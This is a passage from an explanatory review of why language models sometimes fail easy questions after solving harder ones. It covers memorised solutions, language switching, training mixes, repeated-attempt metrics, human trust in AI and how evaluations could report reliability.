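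None of the models used extended reasoning in this experiment, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. An older test suggests that reasoning does not remove the problem. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 simple Chinese word problems that models usually solve and changed a condition in each. In one original, the task is to find when two cars meet if they start 300 km apart and drive towards each other. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

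OpenAI's o1 fell from 86% on the originals to 30% on the altered problems, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%. The average loss across all the models was 52 points. Scores still dropped sharply when a model needed only one correct answer in five attempts, so bad luck in sampling is not the main explanation.

The models might have treated the change as a typing error and answered the original question. Yan and colleagues therefore told them that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score to 41% and R1's to 26%, but the average loss was still 47 points. The instruction also made some models read the original problems too strictly and question ordinary words such as "fair".

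Also, 32 of the altered problems have no solution, and noticing this may be harder than solving the original. But these problems can't account for most of the failures, because even if R1 failed all 32, it solved only about 28% of the other 126.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same behaviour on riddles and logic puzzles altered to make them trivial. The models usually kept using the reasoning for the original puzzles. Ko and colleagues also suspected memorisation in DepthQA, but on weaker evidence.

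If a familiar solution causes the failure on the easy question, the model may also have solved the hard question by remembering the answer. The reversal then looks surprising because the success on the hard question made the model seem more capable than it was.

### Switching to another language

Some models reason in different languages depending on how hard a problem is. Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested this in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* with PolyMath, a set of mathematics problems in many languages at four difficulty levels. They used eight of the languages and told each model to reason and answer in the language of the question.

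The table shows the results of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on school problems (the lowest level) and on high-school and university problems (the next level).

| Language | Accuracy, low level | Accuracy, medium level | Reasoned in that language, low level | Reasoned in that language, medium level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 4.5% | 35.7% | 89.9% | 1.9% |
| Telugu | 22.9% | 41.9% | 99.2% | 11.7% |
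| Bengali | 47.5% | 50.9% | 97.9% | 1.6% |

On the easy Swahili problems, the model mostly followed the instruction to reason in Swahili, and it nearly always failed. On the harder ones, it hardly ever reasoned in Swahili, and its success rate was about eight times as high. If we paired easy and harder problems at random and treated the results as independent, the model would solve only the harder problem in 34% of pairs and only the easier one in 3%.

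Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solves more problems when it shifts to the language that dominates its internal processing. This is plausible, since training text in Swahili is scarce. But the difficulty and the language of reasoning changed together, so we can't separate their effects using these figures. School problems may also contain more everyday language, while university problems rely more on formulas that look the same in every language. A model with poor Swahili could then do worse on the school problems whatever language it reasoned in.

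The most direct test would be to have the model solve the same easy Swahili problems twice, reasoning once in Swahili and once in English. If the switch is the cause, reasoning in English should remove most of the failures.

The effect also depends heavily on the model. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which is larger, showed no sudden change of language between levels in any of the eight languages. It never reasoned in Arabic on Arabic problems, even at the lowest level, so it could not switch away from Arabic at higher levels. Switching languages also cannot explain reversals on English questions when the model reasons in English throughout. Most of the results from ConsisEval and similar tests are probably of this kind.

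### The mix of training problems

Training could also make a model more or less prone to reversals. To test this, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3-8B on problems from GSM8K. They chose 2,500 easy problems and 2,500 hard ones, based on the number of reasoning steps. From these they built training sets of 2,500 problems each, with different proportions of hard ones, and they repeated the training three times for each proportion.

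Both the consistency score (CS) and the relative consistency score generally rose with the share of hard problems. The best result came from a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy problems, which did better than hard problems alone.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they put one to four worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model. Examples of hard problems made the model more consistent than examples of easy ones did, and consistency rose with the number of examples. One possible reason is that longer examples lead the model to write out its steps more carefully.

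Because the researchers controlled the training mix, these differences are better evidence of cause than a comparison between finished models. But part of the gain in CS may be ordinary improvement on easy questions, and the experiment covers only one small model and one kind of problem. Finding a training mix that reduces reversals also does not establish what caused them.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the full range of difficulty. Skills learned on easy questions often failed to carry over to hard ones, and vice versa. They ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty using results from thousands of language models, with no human judgement.

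The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Yang and colleagues defined difficulty by the number of steps and used school arithmetic, where even the hard problems take only a few steps. Kordi and colleagues defined it by which questions models fail, so their questions may be hard for reasons other than extra steps. They also measured accuracy, not reversals. Their recommendation to include a range of difficulties in training fits the finding that a mixture worked better than hard problems alone.

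Limited transfer could add reversals, because a model that improves only on hard questions will more often solve one while failing the easy question paired with it.

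## What do reversals show about reliability that accuracy does not?

Two models can have the same accuracy and still differ greatly in how far a user can rely on them. Suppose a test pairs each easy question with a different hard one. One model, Steep, solves 100% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones. Another, Flat, solves 80% of each. Both have an accuracy of 80%.

Steep answers every easy question correctly, so its reversal rate is 0% and a user who delegates only easy questions never gets a wrong answer from it. Flat gives that user a wrong answer 20% of the time. Its reversal rate is 16% (0.80 × 0.20) if its results on the two questions in a pair are independent.

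If Flat's results on the two questions in a pair are not independent, it might solve both in 80% of the pairs and neither in the rest. Its reversal rate would then be 0%, but it would still fail 20% of the easy questions. A user who delegates easy questions therefore needs to know the model's accuracy on them, because a low reversal rate does not make it safe for that use. Reversals matter to someone who has seen the model solve a hard question and wants to know whether to trust it with the easier one. After solving the hard question, Flat would fail the easier one 20% of the time if its results were independent, but never if it always solved both or neither.

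### Do the errors recur?

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model that solves a question once will solve it again. A model with a 0.9 chance of solving each question gets all of ten independent attempts right on only about 35% of questions (0.9¹⁰). A model that always solves the same 90% of questions and never solves the rest gets all ten right on 90%.

The measure pass^k, from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark that simulates customer service, captures this difference. It is the chance that a model succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The older pass@k requires only one success in *k* attempts. Researchers estimate pass^k from a larger number of attempts by calculating the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. If a model succeeds on 8 of 10 attempts, for example, the estimate for *k* = 2 is (8 × 7) ÷ (10 × 9), or about 62%.

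*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o solved 60% of tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. The second figure would have been 1.7% if GPT-4o had a 60% chance of solving every task, and 60% if it had always solved the same tasks. It evidently solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

Mehta also ran four newer agents, models that take a series of actions such as searching and reading documents. Each attempted 200 questions ten times. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because many errors recurred. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, 61% came on questions where it followed only one or two different sequences of actions in ten runs, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B.

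Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed worked better. It raised three agents from between 74% and 82% correct to about 88%, though they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained only one point. A user could apply the same check to easy questions. It would catch most chance failures, but it would miss a systematic reversal in which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

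Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent study of repeated attempts, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, giving each agent five attempts at every task in τ-bench and in GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They also reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability.

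This conclusion depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. An agent with success rate *p* on a task has an outcome consistency of (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from perfect consistency to none, although no user would prefer the older version. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from ability, but pass^k is closer to what most users want, because an agent that always fails scores zero.

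Neither pass^k nor outcome consistency shows whether a model's errors fall on easy or hard questions. If Steep and Flat gave the same answers on every attempt, both would have a pass^k of 80% for any *k* and an outcome consistency of 1, but Flat would still fail a fifth of the easy questions. Easy-hard pairs show whether a model failed a question that a user would expect it to get right based on its other successes, whereas repeated attempts show only whether a failure recurs.

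### What people expect after a success

When someone solves a hard problem, it is often sensible to infer that they can solve easier ones. Suppose half the pupils in a class are strong and solve 99% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones, while the other half solve 80% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones. A pupil picked at random has about a 90% chance of solving an easy question. If that pupil has just solved a hard question, they are probably one of the strong ones, so the chance rises to 97%. Solving an easy question instead would have raised it by only one percentage point.

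This reasoning is wrong for Flat, whose chance of solving the easy question stays at 80%. On ConsisEval's programming pairs, GPT-4 Turbo solved 88.1% of the easy tasks when it had solved the paired hard task, only slightly more than the 85.5% it solved overall.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply this reasoning to AI. They used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, and its success was almost unrelated to how difficult the problems were for humans. But the 911 people who predicted its results expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

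Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and reconsidered their prediction for another. A success raised expectations more if the problem was hard for people. The published estimates imply a difference of about 13 percentage points between the easiest and hardest problems shown. A failure lowered expectations more if the problem was easy, with a difference of about 5 points.

All the predictions in this part of the experiment were about hard problems, because expectations for easy ones were already too high to rise much. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much success on a hard problem increases trust in answers to easy ones. But those high expectations suggest that many users would not think to check the easy answers.

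A follow-up experiment tested how people act on such beliefs. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on two sets of problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set. Participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI, seeing after each whether their pick had succeeded, and then chose one for further problems of each kind. When the AI had a name and a chatty presentation, 34% of participants chose it for both sets, giving up 12 points of accuracy on the easy problems. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference between them is uncertain, but a fair number of participants over-trusted the AI even after seeing dozens of results.

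In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people's expectations of a model change, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. They usually left it unchanged when the two questions were drawn at random. The researchers call the pattern of revisions the "human generalization function".

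A more capable model can be less reliable in use, as two imaginary models illustrate. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails single-variable calculus, which is normally taught first. A user may correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but trust the second with all three subjects. If the user asks each model equal numbers of questions on every subject they trust it with, the second will get a third of them wrong and the first none.

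The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their results matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest when the imagined user needed to be only 50% sure before delegating a question, and lowest when the user had to be 99% sure. But scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the expectations came from a small language model trained on the survey, not from people who had used these eight models. The score at that level also depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers a model gets wrong, so making fewer mistakes barely raises GPT-4's score.

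People may also fail to correct their expectations with experience. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

Users who notice a system failing at an easy task may come to distrust it, even if it is useful. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents useless answers from the chatbot. One group saw answers that at least concerned a related topic, and the other saw mistakes a person would hardly make. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of the second.

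People don't always react this way. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The errors were all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

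The study could have missed an effect of a cent or two. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that people may tolerate odd errors when the pattern is clear, as it was in this study. When reversals are scattered over many kinds of question, users have no such pattern to learn.

### Long and short tasks for agents

For agents, researchers often measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) compare the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, the ratio of the first length to the second is log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5, or 0.32. They estimate that the actual ratio has been about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, and 0.04 for people.

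A low ratio means that success declines slowly as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues treat this as a strength, since an agent or person with a slow decline still completes some very long tasks. It is a weakness on short tasks, because if two agents both succeed on half of 16-hour tasks, the one with the slower decline will fail more one-hour tasks.

Mythos had a 50% success rate at a task length of 16 hours. The table shows what different ratios would imply for an agent at that level. The last two columns are new calculations. They assume a simple curve in which the success probability is 0.5 raised to the power (task length ÷ 16 hours)^*s*, with *s* chosen to fit the ratio.

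| Ratio | 80% success at | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 15-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (constant risk) | 5.2 hours | 96% | 99% |
| 0.2 (leading models) | 3.2 hours | 91% | 96% |
| 0.04 (people) | 38 minutes | 77% | 85% |

With a ratio of 0.2, a user who delegated fifty 15-minute tasks a week would see about two failures. If we paired 16-hour tasks with unrelated one-hour tasks, the agent would complete only the longer task in about 5% of pairs. These cases are not strict reversals, because the short task isn't part of the long one. The figures for short tasks are extrapolated from two points on the curve.

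Models have become more reliable on short tasks even though the ratio has stayed stable. GPT-4 had a 50% success rate on four-minute tasks, so with a ratio of 0.2 it would have had an 80% success rate on 48-second tasks. Both lengths have since grown about 240-fold. The human ratio is also a doubtful target, since some people may have failed short tasks because they lacked a specialist skill or lost interest.

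How much the remaining failures matter depends on whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone. Reversals make review less effective if reviewers concentrate on the hard tasks and approve the easy ones without checking them. Zhou and colleagues found that people often miss errors even when they do check.

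### Reliable for whom?

In the strict engineering view, no model has a single level of reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines reliability as the probability that a system will provide the required service without failure during stated future use. That probability depends on how often the user makes each kind of request, called the "operational profile", and on what the user counts as a failure.

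In one of Zhao's examples, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the user can expect GPT-4o to answer 87% correctly. A user with the opposite mix can expect 59%.

Counting faults has the same problem. Zhao cites a 1984 study of large IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. By the same logic, a model with many reversals on questions a user never asks may be more reliable for that user than a model with one reversal on a question they ask every day.

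This objection applies to Steep and Flat too. Steep fails 40% of hard questions and Flat fails 20% of all questions, so Steep makes fewer errors only if more than half of the user's questions are easy. A user with mostly hard questions should choose Flat, despite its reversal rate of 16%. Users therefore can't tell from a general reversal rate which model is more reliable for them, especially if the rate comes from questions that researchers chose because models tend to fail them. Zhao compares tests made of such questions to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the manoeuvres a learner finds difficult, whereas a driving examination is meant to judge how the learner will do on ordinary roads.

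But users rarely have an operational profile. Many decide after trying a few tasks, and they may pick hard ones because these seem the most demanding test. The reversal rate indicates how badly that method can mislead them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability on particular tasks is uneven and hard to infer. Zhao's approach would avoid the problem by testing the model on the user's own mix of tasks, but individuals usually won't manage the record-keeping and statistical work this takes, though a company might. Zhao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the full approach in practice.

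### What an evaluation would have to report

Evaluators would help users most by publishing the result for each question, including which pair it belongs to, whether it is the easier or harder one, and the number of attempts and successes. With these results, unlike with an average, users could calculate accuracy on easy and hard questions, pass^k and the reversal rate, and weight the results by how often they ask each kind of question.

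Repeated attempts at a question should include different wordings. Zhao cites a finding that changes in format that kept the meaning the same moved the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. A model that answers an easy question correctly ten times in one wording could look perfectly reliable and still fail when a user phrases the question differently.

Evaluators also need to report how they checked the answer keys, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. The agents were more accurate on those 26 tasks than on the full set, and their stated confidence matched their results better.

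A model that declines to answer may serve a user better than one that guesses, so the report should separate refusals from errors at each level of difficulty. Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, proposes looking for a "safe operating area", a range of questions on which a model either answers correctly or declines to answer. One way to create such an area is to have the model decline whenever its confidence is below a threshold.

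This works only if confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. In Mehta's comparison of three agents, stated confidence did this little or no better than chance, scoring between 0.48 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between repeated runs did better, scoring between 0.65 and 0.74.

Finally, the report must define a serious failure and state how certain the estimate is. Zhao imagines a company that will use a billing assistant only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. The estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so the assistant does not qualify. Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. At the same failure rate, the company would need to test about 1,500 conversations to bring the limit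 below 2.5%, and it might have to repeat the test when the model or customers' questions change.
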